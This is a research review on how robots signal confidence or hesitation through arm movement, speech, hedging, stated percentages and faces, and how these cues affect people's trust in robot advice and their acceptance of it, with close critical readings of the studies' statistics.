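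### A model of confident and hesitant movement

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, address uncertainty about what the robot perceives. They wanted to say exactly which features of an arm's movement make it look confident, curious, hesitant or fearful. They started from Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing how people move, and used four of its qualities, each on a scale from −1 to +1:

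- Weight (W) runs from light to strong, and reflects how forcefully the robot commits to an action.
- Time (T) runs from sustained to sudden, and reflects urgency.
- Flow (F) runs from free to bound, and reflects how tightly the robot controls its movement.
- Space (S) runs from indirect to direct, and reflects how narrowly it attends to the target.

They combine these into two dimensions. Commitment is how far the robot puts its movement into completing the task, as opposed to withdrawing from it. Vigilance is how much of its movement goes into checking and looking around:

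C = c₁W + c₂T

V = v₁F − v₂S

The weights c₁ and c₂ are positive and add up to 1, as do v₁ and v₂, so C and V also stay between −1 and +1. Space has a minus sign because a robot that attends only to its target is not looking around. A strong, sudden movement has a commitment of 1 whatever the weights are. If the weights are equal, a strong but sustained movement has a commitment of 0.

Pure confidence combines full commitment with the lowest vigilance (C = 1, V = −1). A curious robot is just as committed but keeps looking around (C = 1, V = 1). A fearful robot withdraws while watching closely (C = −1, V = 1). A hesitant robot wavers between approaching and withdrawing, so both values are near zero. Bector and colleagues also say that a robot that stops has zero commitment, so C alone doesn't distinguish wavering from standing still. Telling them apart requires a record of how the movement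 changes over time.

To turn these ideas into motion, Bector and colleagues split the velocity of the robot's hand into a part directed at the target and a part at right angles to it. If v is the velocity and ĝ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the hand to the target, the hand closes in at the rate

ρ = v · ĝ

The hand moves toward the target when ρ is positive, moves away when ρ is negative, and stays at the same distance when ρ is zero. The rest of the velocity carries the hand around the target. Dividing that sideways speed by the distance to the target gives ω, the rate at which the hand's angle to the target changes.

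For example, a hand 50 cm from its target might move towards it at 4 cm per second and sideways at 3 cm per second. Its total speed is 5 cm per second, since 4² + 3² = 5². In the model, ρ expresses commitment and ω expresses vigilance. Here, ρ is 4 cm per second and ω is 3/50, or 0.06 radians per second (about 3.4 degrees per second). A hand heading straight for the target at the same total speed would have a ρ of 5 cm per second and an ω of zero.

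This split gives four basic movements: approach, pause, retreat and probe. In a probe, the hand circles the target at a constant distance. Bector and colleagues add a twitch, in which the arm tilts or shivers while the hand stays in place. The hand points at the target throughout, like a face with the wrist camera for eyes.

Bector and colleagues built four sequences on a physical arm, had three movement experts judge them, and adjusted the settings by hand, because the formulas do not generate the movements by themselves. They then made animations of the arm for an online study. The model cannot yet convert a robot's actual uncertainty into movement.

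| | Confident | Curious | Hesitant | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Length of each pause | 1.67 s | 1.25 s | 1.67 s | 1.25 s |
| Retreats | none | none | 3 of 5 cm | 1 of 6 cm |
| Peak acceleration in approach | 0.1 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |
| Other movement | none | 20° sideways looks | none | 6° shiver |
| Viewers who chose the intended state | 47 of 55 | 29 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 38 of 55 |

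The confident arm stood still for 1.67 seconds and the hesitant one for more than 8 seconds. The hesitant arm also backed away a total of 15 cm and then covered that distance again, adding 30 cm to its path. Its peak acceleration while approaching was 0.05 m/s², half the confident arm's 0.1 m/s². But when it pulled back, its acceleration peaked at 0.6 m/s², twelve times as high as during its approach.

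The fearful arm approached as sharply as the confident one, so viewers could not have identified the confident arm from acceleration alone. The fearful arm differed in that it paused more, shivered and retreated abruptly, with acceleration peaking at 2 m/s² during the retreat.

The 55 participants saw the four animations together and chose a state for each from six options, which included "none" and "other". The intended state was the most common choice for every animation, ranging from 85 percent of participants for the confident arm to 53 percent for the curious arm. Fourteen participants labeled the hesitant arm fearful, and 13 labeled the curious arm hesitant.

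Random guessing would be right one time in six, but that baseline is too low. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have worked out some labels by elimination, since there were four animations and all four intended states were among the options. A supervisor will usually see one robot moving in one way, with no confident version for comparison. However, participants had described the animations in their own words before they saw the options, and the most frequent words were "confident", "curious", "confused" and "scared". "Confused" is close enough to "hesitant" for most purposes.

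The participants also compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 showed a significant preference. Almost everybody thought the hesitant arm looked more hesitant when it retreated five times rather than once (54 people to 1), and most thought so when it retreated further (42 to 8). The confident arm looked more confident with a shorter pause (46 to 2) and a greater acceleration (49 to 1). The accelerations compared were 0.5 and 1.5 m/s², both far above the 0.1 m/s² in the main test, so the result is weak evidence about small differences at low speed.

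Longer pauses, more retreats and a gentler approach also made the fearful arm look more fearful. Viewers seem able to tell from these features that something is wrong, but not what. That may be enough for a supervisor to decide whether to look more closely.

Bector and colleagues tested whether viewers recognised the states and how strongly the movements expressed them. They did not measure trust or ask viewers to decide whether to let the arm continue.

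### From recognising a cue to trusting the robot

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, in situations such as meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. Spot either gave no signal or signalled by leaning or gesturing with its body, or with lights, speech or text on a display. After each video, participants predicted what Spot would do next, said how sure they were, and rated how much they would trust it to move safely around people.

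Without a signal, people predicted the robot's next action correctly about 14 percent of the time. Body movement raised this to about 44 percent, lights to 58, speech to 82 and text to 88. Speech and text had an advantage because they named the action, for instance "turning left".

Participants were slightly less sure of their predictions when the robot used body movement (about 4.2 on a 7-point scale) than when it gave no signal (4.7), although they were right three times as often. With speech or text, they were surer (above 5.5). Takayama and colleagues, by contrast, had found that anticipatory movement in their animated clips made viewers surer but not more accurate. People's confidence about what a robot is doing is evidently a poor guide to whether they have understood it.

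Trust ratings did not differ significantly between any of the signals. They averaged about 4.5 with no signal and a little over 5 with speech or text, and body movement brought no improvement. Trust fell only slightly even when Spot's words and body contradicted each other. Spot's movements showed where it was going, not how sure it was, so this is indirect evidence about confidence cues, but it suggests that people can get useful information from a robot's body without trusting the robot more.

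In *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineering students watched in person as a wheeled robot with one arm helped a researcher with an assembly task. Language models planned the robot's behaviour, which included nodding, speaking and showing confusion when a request was unclear. The students found its actions easy to understand (a median of 4 out of 5), but their median rating for trust, safety and comfort combined was a neutral 3.

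The students gave a median answer of 4, which means agreement, to the statement that they would not trust the robot to hold objects safely. They gave the same median answer to the statement that the robot did not behave predictably, but Pashangpour and colleagues take that one to mean that students found it predictable. Both interpretations can't be right if the two statements used the same scale. The study also had no less expressive robot for comparison, so we can't tell from the students' ratings what the expressive behaviour contributed.

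Expressive movement may simply make robots more engaging. In *ELEGNT*, a project at Apple, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed 21 people videos of a robot shaped like a desk lamp. Participants rated the robot more highly when its movements expressed attention, intention or emotion than when it moved only as the task required, especially in social tasks such as conversation. Hu and colleagues mention that such movement might improve trust, but they did not ask participants to rate it. The findings also may not apply to approving an inspection plan, which is very different from having a conversation with a lamp.

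*Robo Toons* (Schmitt, Prahl and Ho, 2021) tested animation principles on robots without human features and found some evidence that moderately exaggerated movement could increase trust and reduce fear. It also found that people expect robots to move quickly and that slow movement increases fear. Exaggeration makes a movement easier to notice, which is different from making the robot look certain.

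The finding on slowness is a problem for anybody who wants robots to show doubt by moving gently, because a person standing beside the arm might find it more frightening just when it is being careful. Waiting is another problem. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, found that longer waits for a partner's action reduced both trust and reliance, online and face to face with a robot.

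Smooth movement may also signal confidence, but the evidence that it affects trust is mixed. In a study by van den Brule and colleagues, people who watched a simulated robot found it more trustworthy when it moved smoothly than when it trembled, but the difference disappeared when people interacted with the robot in virtual reality. Some engineers already assume this effect. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses the jerkiness of a robot's movement to help estimate a person's trust, on the grounds that jerky movements can seem erratic.

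*Human-Robot Trust* (2013), a follow-up thesis, examined whether the length of the task explained this. Participants and a virtual robot picked brown balls from a conveyor belt. Participants could avoid a penalty by correcting the robot's mistakes, which is close to a supervisor's job. Smooth movement made no significant difference to trustworthiness. The thesis suggests that there may be no effect, or that participants were too busy for it to appear.

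Being busy seems a likely reason, because something similar happened with a physical robot. In *Robot Pressure*, Stanton and Stevens (2014) had 59 students play a shell game on a screen, tracking a hidden object as three cups changed places. A NAO robot, controlled by a hidden person, sat beside them and sometimes suggested a different answer. For some students, it moved gently as if breathing, or turned its head as if following the cups.

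Neither movement changed how often students adopted the robot's answer. Many said they had not noticed the head movement because they were watching the game. Task difficulty had a much larger effect, with students taking the robot's advice in 16 percent of cases at the easiest level and 32 percent at the hardest. The movements were meant to make the robot look lifelike, not to show confidence, but a supervisor watching several robots could miss a confidence cue in the same way.

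An average trust rating can also hide an improvement in trust calibration. If half of a robot's attempts fail, and its movements lower trust by one point before each failure and raise it by one point before each success, the average stays the same. To detect the improvement, researchers would have to link the robot's movements to its chances of success and record people's trust or decisions for each attempt.

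Bector and colleagues describe two studies that come closer to this. In a 2025 study by Bangalore Raghu and colleagues, observers associated a robot arm's hesitant movements with a lower chance of success, which is the right conclusion if the robot hesitates only when it has reason to. Van den Brule and colleagues had a robot give nonverbal warning signals before it performed poorly, and found that these signals can help people form more appropriate expectations of it.

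## Is advice accepted more often when the robot seems sure of it?

People tend to reject a particular suggestion more often when the robot signals doubt about it. But a robot that seems unsure about everything it says can get more agreement than one that seems sure of everything, at least when it is explaining why something happened.

A robot's confidence could plausibly make a supervisor more or less likely to accept its advice. People who are sure of an answer are more often right, so a supervisor has some reason to take a robot's confidence as a sign that its plan is sound. But someone who frowns and says a question is difficult may have thought harder about it than someone who answers at once, so the supervisor might also take doubt as a sign of care.

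### Doubt as a warning

*Proposing Artificial Subtle Expressions as an Intuitive Notification Methodology* (Komatsu, Yamada and colleagues, 2010) provides some of the clearest evidence that doubt lowers acceptance. In the study, 19 Japanese students played a video game with a small Lego robot beside them. In each of 20 rounds, one of three hills contained a coin worth 50 yen (about 50 US cents), and the robot said which hill it expected to hold the coin. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot's speech. A half-second beep followed each suggestion and either stayed at 400 Hz or fell from 400 to 250 Hz. Nobody mentioned the beeps to the students beforehand.

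On average, students rejected 1.73 of 10 suggestions after a steady beep and 4.58 of 10 after a falling one. Fourteen of them said they had not noticed the beeps, but they still rejected more suggestions after the falling beep (3.43 of 10, against 2.28 after the steady one). The other five had worked out what the beeps meant. By subtraction, these five rejected 1 of 50 suggestions after a steady beep and 39 of 50 after a falling one. The students who understood the beeps therefore account for about 70 percent of the extra rejections.

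The robot was right every time, so students lost a coin each time they rejected its advice, and the falling beep led the average student to lose nearly three. Students learned only their total score, at the end. The experiment shows that a very simple confidence cue can change how much people rely on a robot, and that people do worse if the cue signals doubt without reason.

Members of the same group then tried movement. In *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013), Yamada and colleagues had a robot turn slowly and hesitantly towards the person before it gave advice it was unsure of, and called the results promising. *Expressing Certainty of a Mobile Robot with Artificial Subtle Expressions* (Terada, Yamada and colleagues, 2013) separated the delay from the slowness of the turn and found that the delay contributed more. Zhou and colleagues similarly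 found that a pause changes how confident a robot arm looks more than its speed does. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) summarise the 2013 work as showing that posture and speed influence how confident a robot seems. The beep experiment remains the group's better evidence on acceptance, because that summary covers only how people perceive the robot.

Robots can also gain acceptance with body language that has little to do with certainty. Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), in *Designing persuasive robots*, found that people complied with a robot's suggestions significantly more when it used nonverbal cues, including gaze, gestures and how close it came, and that bodily cues were more persuasive than vocal ones. A person who looks at you and gestures may seem sure of themselves or just interested in you, so the result is only indirect evidence about confidence.

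### Sounding like an expert

*Rhetorical Robots* (Andrist, Spannan and Mutlu, 2013) came closer to testing confidence by changing how robots spoke. Forty-eight people each planned a tour of a fictional city with two Lego robots. For each of ten stops, the robots described different landmarks and the participant chose one.

The researchers varied how much the robots knew and how expertly they talked. A knowledgeable robot gave four facts about a landmark and a less knowledgeable one gave two. A robot with expert speech used three of five techniques:

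- showing concern for the listener
- mentioning its experience of helping other visitors
- putting facts in a natural order
- using metaphors
- speaking fluently, without long pauses

For example, a robot with expert speech said a cathedral's towers were "as tall as the clouds on some days". The other version paused for 1.5 seconds, then said the cathedral had high towers.

Participants chose landmarks described with expert speech 57 percent of the time. This figure understates the effect, because a third of the participants heard two robots with the same style of speech, and their choices had to count equally for each side. Among the rest, the share works out to about 60 percent. Knowledge had a larger effect than style of speech. When the robots differed in knowledge, participants chose the better-informed robot's landmark about 74 percent of the time, by the same calculation.

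In the questionnaire, participants rated robots with expert speech as more competent, persuasive and sociable, but not significantly more trustworthy (p = .18). They therefore followed these robots' advice more often without reporting significantly more trust in them. Participants did rate robots with more knowledge as more trustworthy. A robot with two facts and expert speech also seemed about as persuasive as one with four facts and plain speech. This is a concern for robots that run on language models, because these models are fluent regardless of how much they know.

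The experiment can't show how much confidence in particular contributed, because a metaphor makes a cathedral more attractive as well as making the speaker sound expert. There was also no wrong choice of landmark. The effect depends on the audience too. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech*, a later study with 96 participants, compared Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon with English-speaking ones in the United States and found that the rhetorical techniques mattered more in Arabic.

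The long silences in this study are the detail most relevant to pondering cues. Andrist and Mutlu used silence in mid-description to mark the novice, although they had also worked on the robots that seemed thoughtful when they glanced away before speaking.

### Doubt as a sign of thought

Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, found that acceptance can rise when a robot expresses doubt. In two experiments, students at George Mason University read problems aloud to a tablet and watched a humanoid robot called Lucas reply. The link was supposedly live, but all the replies were recordings.

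Each problem consisted of a rule and a fact that seemed to break it. In one problem, the rule was that if James does regular aerobic exercise, he strengthens his heart, and the fact was that James did not strengthen his heart. The student asked what followed, and Lucas offered an explanation, such as that James had a congenital heart defect. The student then agreed, disagreed or said they did not understand.

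For half of the 38 students in the first experiment, Lucas appeared confident throughout, with wide-open eyes, raised eyebrows and a straight mouth, and began its answers with phrases like "Oh, I've got it!" or "That's easy." For the other half, it had narrowed eyes, a furrowed brow and a slanted mouth, and said things like "Hmm, that's a tough one" or "Huh, I don't know for sure." The explanations had the same wording and intonation for both groups.

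Students accepted 75 percent of the unsure robot's explanations and 63 percent of the confident robot's. The reported p-value of .04 comes from a one-tailed test, which is appropriate only when researchers have predicted the direction of a result. Khemlani and colleagues had given reasons for expecting either direction and called the result surprising, so a two-tailed test would have been fairer, and its p-value would be about .08. However, the estimates from a second analysis, which allowed for differences between students and between problems, give a two-tailed p-value of .04. With 19 people in each group, this evidence is suggestive.

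The second experiment had 45 students. Lucas gave an explanation for half of the problems and a deduction for the other half. A deduction about James would be that he did not do regular aerobic exercise, which follows from the rule and the fact.

Students accepted 81 percent of the unsure robot's answers and 71 percent of the confident robot's. Khemlani and colleagues attribute the entire difference to the explanations. Since explanations made up half of the answers, the gap for them alone must have been about 20 percentage points. The evidence that doubt affected explanations and deductions differently only just reached significance (p = .05 in one analysis and .045 in the other). Students also accepted 87 percent of the deductions overall, so there was little room for the robot's doubt to increase acceptance of them.

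Many students said they thought Lucas's replies were pre-recorded (45 percent in the first experiment and 58 percent in the second). Khemlani and colleagues conclude that the effect held whether or not students believed the link was live. As they describe it, their analysis allowed for sceptical students agreeing more or less often overall, but it did not test whether expressed doubt affected them in the same way as students who believed in the link.

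Khemlani and colleagues suggest that a speaker who looks unsure seems to be thinking more deeply about the problem and considering alternatives. Explaining why James's heart is no stronger means choosing among several possible causes, so a listener might value a speaker who has considered more of them. The deduction, by contrast, requires only the information in the problem. This account fits the results, but the researchers do not report asking students whether Lucas seemed to have thought harder when he looked unsure. They propose testing the prediction that doubt also raises acceptance of deductions that require people to consider several possibilities.

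Other explanations are also possible. There was no neutral version of Lucas, so his confidence may have lowered agreement, rather than his doubt raising it. A student who has struggled with a problem may not like a robot that calls it easy. Expressing doubt also makes a claim weaker and therefore easier to accept. For example, someone can agree that a heart defect might be the reason without agreeing that it is.

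### Is a plan more like an explanation or a deduction?

A mediator robot's plan can follow from the facts, much like one of Lucas's deductions, or it can depend on an explanation that might be wrong. If a fire breaks out at the north tower and only one vehicle has enough battery to get there, the facts determine which vehicle to send. If an underwater vehicle stops responding, the robot might propose bringing it to the surface because its transmitter has probably failed, but there are other possible explanations, such as an obstacle blocking the signal.

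If the results with Lucas carry over, the supervisor would be just as likely to accept the first plan when the robot looks unsure, and more likely to accept the second. This would be unfortunate, because the second plan is based on a guess and needs more scrutiny.

There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to approving a robot's plans, though. Agreeing with Lucas had no consequences, and students had no way to find out whether James had a heart defect. Approving a plan commits a vehicle that may be needed elsewhere. In the bartending study by Loth and colleagues, people waited for more evidence before taking an action they could not undo. A supervisor may therefore agree with a hesitant explanation but still refuse to act on it.

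### Polite hedges and real ones

People also hedge to be polite, saying "maybe you can try this" when they know what to do. IEEE Spectrum's *Polite Robot Overlords Will Be More Persuasive* describes a study by Torrey, who filmed robots and people giving advice to actors who played novice bakers. Volunteers who watched the videos rated advisers who hedged as more competent, more likeable and less controlling, and the effect was stronger for robots than for people.

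Khemlani and colleagues cite earlier research with the opposite result, in which people rated statements more negatively if they contained phrases such as "sort of" or "probably". The results may differ because the speakers were hedging different things. Torrey's advisers softened instructions, which would otherwise have sounded bossy, while a "probably" in a statement of fact weakens the claim itself. Torrey's volunteers also rated advice given to somebody else and did not have to take it themselves.

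People also hedge to be polite, which makes hedges less useful as confidence cues. Fussell, who worked on the advice research at Carnegie Mellon University, told Steele that "people use these strategies even when they know exactly" (*Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers*, 2014). A mediator robot that says "maybe" before every proposal may be pleasant to work with, but the supervisor will not be able to tell from its "maybe" when it is really unsure.

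Hesitation can also change what people think a robot said. In two experiments that the Hong Kong Polytechnic University reported in 2025, a humanoid robot answered requests and questions either fluently or with hesitations. The 63 participants in the first experiment watched the conversations on video and then took a memory test. They were significantly more likely to interpret the robot's answers as rejections when it hesitated. Another 59 people, who listened to the same conversations, showed the same bias. If a supervisor asks whether a drone can reach a tower and the mediator robot says "um" before answering, the supervisor may think the answer was no.

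Wording also affects how much people like a system whose confidence turns out to be unreliable. In *How Can We Live with Overconfident or Unconfident Systems?*, Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2012) repeated the coin game with 20 students and a simulated car navigation system in place of the robot. This time students learned after each choice whether they had found the coin. The system expressed high or low confidence with a beep, its tone of voice, or words equivalent to "definitely" and "I guess so". For half the students, confident suggestions were always right and unsure ones always wrong, while for the rest, both kinds were right half the time.

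Students rated the system on 18 questions, with a possible total of 18 to 126 points:

| How the system showed confidence | Confidence matched accuracy | Confidence was uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Beep | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Tone of voice | 75.1 | 49.4 |
| Words | 68.1 | 48.6 |

Human-like expressions earned the system more goodwill than beeps when they were accurate, but less when they were inaccurate. Komatsu and colleagues report that the form of expression did not significantly affect how many suggestions students accepted. However, they averaged over confident and unsure suggestions, so if human-like expressions raised acceptance of one kind and lowered acceptance of the other, the two effects could cancel out.

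### A scout that states its confidence

The experiments closest to a supervisor's job come from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched buildings in an online game with a simulated scout robot. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

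Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen. Some robots gave only their verdict, and others described what their sensors had detected or added a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

The robot's software estimated the probability of danger from all its sensors and used that estimate to set the confidence percentage the robot stated. Conflicting evidence lowered the percentage, for example when the camera showed nothing but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, so the robot was less sure when it was wrong.

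Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, added a version that reported on only two sensors, the chemical detector and the faulty camera. This gave participants no way of telling when the camera had missed something. The two papers give matching averages for the other versions, so they seem to describe many of the same participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The larger analysis covers 202 people. These are the results for the faulty robot:

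| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Stated confidence and the three-sensor report significantly raised trust, correct decisions and completed missions, but the differences in how often people followed the advice were not significant. The two-sensor report barely changed trust or correct decisions. This helps answer whether people trust robots that think aloud for the information they give or for seeming human, because here talking without helping barely raised trust.

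These results are less certain because the researchers ran the two-sensor version in an earlier round than the three-sensor and confidence versions. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had robots that gave explanations. If those people were doing badly, excluding them makes explanations look more helpful than they were.

When the robot was always right, neither stated confidence nor sensor reports made a significant difference to how often people followed its advice. They followed 93.4 percent of its advice when it gave only a verdict and 87.8 percent when it also stated its confidence. The drop could be due to chance, but a drop would also be expected if hearing a confidence below 100 percent makes people more likely to overrule correct advice.

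### More trust, less acceptance

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) later tested the same idea on 61 students at a US military school. Each student completed eight missions with different versions of the simulated scout, half of which stated their confidence. Each mission had 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three of them. The penalty for a mistake was now the loss of three minutes instead of a life.

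When the robot stated its confidence, students trusted it much more (5.07 against 2.99 on a 7-point scale) but followed less of its advice (78.9 percent against 89.3). They also made more correct decisions (85.1 percent against 69), so judging the robot by acceptance alone would have made stating its confidence look harmful.

The averages also show which advice students stopped following. A decision is correct if the student follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Without stated confidence, students followed 89.3 percent of 15 recommendations, or 13.4, and made 69 percent of 15 decisions correctly, or 10.35. If R is the number of right recommendations they followed and W the number of wrong ones, then

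R + W = 13.4

R + (3 − W) = 10.35

Solving these gives an R of about 10.4 and a W of about 3. The same calculation for the robot that stated its confidence gives an R of 10.8 and a W of 1.

| | Verdict only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 12 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

When students saw no confidence figure, they followed nearly all of the wrong advice. When they saw one, they rejected about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations and still followed the right ones about as often. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show this selectivity, which is what calibrated reliance should look like.

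In the 2016 experiment, acceptance instead rose from 74.2 to 84.6 percent when the robot stated its confidence, though not significantly. In both experiments, acceptance with stated confidence was close to the robot's actual accuracy, which was about 83 percent in 2016 and 80 percent in the later study. Participants in 2016 may have been more cautious at first because a mistake was fatal. An informative confidence cue can evidently raise or lower acceptance, depending on whether people were following the robot too little or too much.

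Students felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence (3.65 against 2.75), but they were worse at identifying its faulty part (27.5 percent correct against 41.4 percent). Wang and colleagues suggest that students relied on the confidence percentage and stopped trying to work out what was wrong. A supervisor deciding whether to repair a robot or take control of it would need more information than the robot's confidence.

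The experiment also tested something like the remorse that Hastie and colleagues proposed. Some versions of the robot admitted each mistake and promised to update their software after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on students' trust, how often they followed the robot's advice, or how often they made the correct decision. Students never saw the robot improve, so they had no evidence that it would keep its promise.

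### Why doubt can work both ways

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the researchers varied the robots' doubt. Lucas was either sure or unsure for a whole session, so students could not use its manner to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They could take it only as part of the robot's character, perhaps as modesty or thoroughness. The Lego robot's beeps and the scout's percentages changed from one suggestion to the next, and people used them to decide which suggestions to follow.

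A mediator robot that frowned before every plan might therefore gain some agreement without helping the supervisor choose. A stated reason for doubt, as in the two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested, might help the supervisor more than a frown because they can check the reason.

None of these experiments compared a robot that always looks unsure with one that looks unsure only when its confidence is low. Researchers could test this by giving the scout Lucas's face and having it show doubt either at every building or only at those where its confidence is low. Acceptance might rise with constant doubt and fall with selective doubt, so they would also need to count how many rejected recommendations were wrong.

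## Do supervisors trust a plan more when a robot with a face presents it?

A face seems to make little difference to how much people trust what a robot tells them. In the two experiments closest to a supervisor's job, people gave a physical robot almost the same trust ratings as a smart speaker or a computer that used the same voice, but they tended to like the robot more. In some other experiments, people complied more readily with a robot in the room than with one on a screen.

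### A robot head against a smart speaker

*Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) compared a robot that had a face with a smart speaker, a comparison missing from the 2019 experiment by Hastie and colleagues. Thirty-one people, nearly all of them students, each dealt with two simulated fires on an offshore platform. Their assistant was a Furhat robot head beside the display for one fire and a Google Home in the same place for the other. A hidden person operated both, choosing from the same prepared lines, and both spoke with the same male voice.

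The assistant raised the alarm, reported what the offshore robots had found, and asked which of two drones and two wheeled robots to send. Participants had a few minutes to put the fire out before an evacuation would begin. The assistant asked for decisions instead of proposing plans, so the experiment did not measure whether participants would accept a robot's plans. It measured trust with a questionnaire and recorded how quickly participants made their choices.

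After each fire, participants filled in the same 14-item Schaefer questionnaire that Hastie and colleagues had used. Average trust was 83.55 out of 100 for the head and 83.02 for the speaker (p = .716). The comparison is fairly precise because everyone rated both assistants, though an experiment with 31 people can still miss a real difference. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.4 points in the speaker's favour to about 3.5 points in the head's. The face is therefore unlikely to increase trust much, at least on this scale and over sessions that averaged 4 minutes.

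At the end, Robb and colleagues asked participants which assistant they would trust more in an emergency. Fifty-four percent chose the head, 23 percent the speaker and 23 percent neither (p = .040), which works out to 17, 7 and 7 people.

That p-value comes from a test of whether the three answers were equally popular, not whether people favoured the head over the speaker. The 24 people who picked one of the two split 17 to 7, which gives a p-value of about .06. Participants also said which assistant they preferred and which was better at helping to manage the emergency, but neither answer gave a significant result, so the evidence for a preference for the head is suggestive at best.

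### Why a rating and a comparison can disagree

Many small preferences can decide a direct comparison while hardly changing the average rating. Suppose that 17 people trust the head one point more on the 100-point scale, 7 trust the speaker one point more, and 7 trust both equally. The average ratings would differ by only a third of a point, but 17 people would favor the head in a direct comparison and only 7 would favor the speaker.

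People could answer "neither", but Robb and colleagues point out that most participants still wanted to rank the assistants, and that someone who was almost undecided might have picked one and then found reasons for the choice. One participant, for example, found the robot more responsive, while another thought the speaker was faster and understood instructions better, although the researchers had designed the two to differ only in the head and its social cues.

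The questionnaire and the comparison also measure different things. Several questionnaire items are about performance, which the researchers had tried to make alike for both assistants. For the comparison, they asked participants to imagine an emergency, when a reassuring face might matter more. Five participants said the face reassured them, but two trusted the robot less because of how its face looked.

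### A face that showed feelings

The head looked afraid when the alarm went off, sad when it couldn't fulfil a request, frustrated when time ran out and happy when the fire was out in time. These expressions were brief, and its face was neutral for most of the session. It looked at the participant when it spoke to them, and at the display when the offshore robots were moving and nobody was talking.

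Robb and colleagues did not make the head look thoughtful or confident, so they did not test the 2019 position paper's claim that such signs raise trust. The closest thing to evidence on signs of thinking is one participant's comment that it was "easier to tell whether the personal assistant was processing or listening" when it had a face.

The study also tested the face, expressions and eye movements only in combination, so it is unclear which of them caused any effect. This includes the study's clearest result on behaviour, which was that participants took significantly less time to say which offshore robot to send when the head asked them than when the speaker did. The effect was medium-sized.

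Eye contact might explain this. Robb and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which people solved quiz puzzles much faster with a Furhat that moved its eyes to meet theirs than with one that didn't. Both versions had a face, so the eye movements must have made the difference. Repeating the offshore experiment with an additional head that kept its eyes and face still would show whether eye movements matter there too.

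Deciding sooner helps in a fire only if the decision is good. The drones were faster than the wheeled robots, so whether participants put out the fire in time depended largely on which robots they chose. The share who did so did not differ significantly between the head and the speaker.

Participants also rarely looked at the speaker, but they looked at the head much more. Changes in their pupils suggested that they were working harder with the head during the first part of the task, when they were finding out about the fire. Robb and colleagues interpret both results as signs of greater engagement. But supervisors can't watch the offshore robots on the display while they are looking at the mediator robot. Four participants called the face distracting, while two said it helped them pay attention.

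### Good and bad advice on a hospital ward

A better test of reliance includes some advice that people should refuse. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) ran such a test with 24 nurses and doctors. Each participant managed a simulated labour ward, assigning nurses to patients and patients to rooms. This is much like a supervisor's job, since staff and rooms are always a little short and the situation keeps changing.

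Advice came either from a NAO robot in the room, which gestured as it spoke, or from the computer alone. Both used the same synthetic voice, and the advice also appeared as text on the screen. Participants clicked a button to accept or reject each recommendation, which gave a direct measure of acceptance, and completed a questionnaire about trust after each session.

The software behind the advice had learned from more than 3,000 decisions that seven experienced nurses made in the simulation. It gave good advice by recommending the assignment it ranked highest and bad advice by recommending the one it ranked lowest. Some bad recommendations were impossible, such as putting a patient in an occupied room. Others were merely unwise, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who already had patients when another nurse had none.

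Each participant completed four 10-minute sessions, one for each combination of adviser and quality of advice. The two sessions with good advice came one after the other, as did the two with bad advice. The researchers did not tell participants whether the advice was good or bad.

| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Bad advice accepted | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
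| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 4.16 |

Participants accepted slightly more of the robot's advice than the computer's, whether the advice was good or bad, and made the right decision about 89 percent of the time with the robot and 88 percent with the computer. None of these differences was significant. An equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close enough to count as the same, indicated that average trust ratings for the two differed by less than one point.

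The quality of the advice affected trust far more than whether a robot or a computer gave it. Trust averaged 5.17 when the advice was good and 3.22 when it was bad, a gap of nearly two points. The gap between the robot and the computer was 0.06.

The professionals in the study liked the robot more than the computer, but they did not trust it significantly more or accept significantly more of its advice. Their answers significantly favoured the robot on 7 of 37 questions, including whether the adviser could be a friend and how sociable it was, and favoured the computer on none.

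The nurses and doctors also took about as long to respond to the robot (2.27 seconds) as to the computer (2.14 seconds), so the quicker decisions that Robb and colleagues observed may not happen with every robot. NAO can't move its eyes, and participants could also read text at their own speed.

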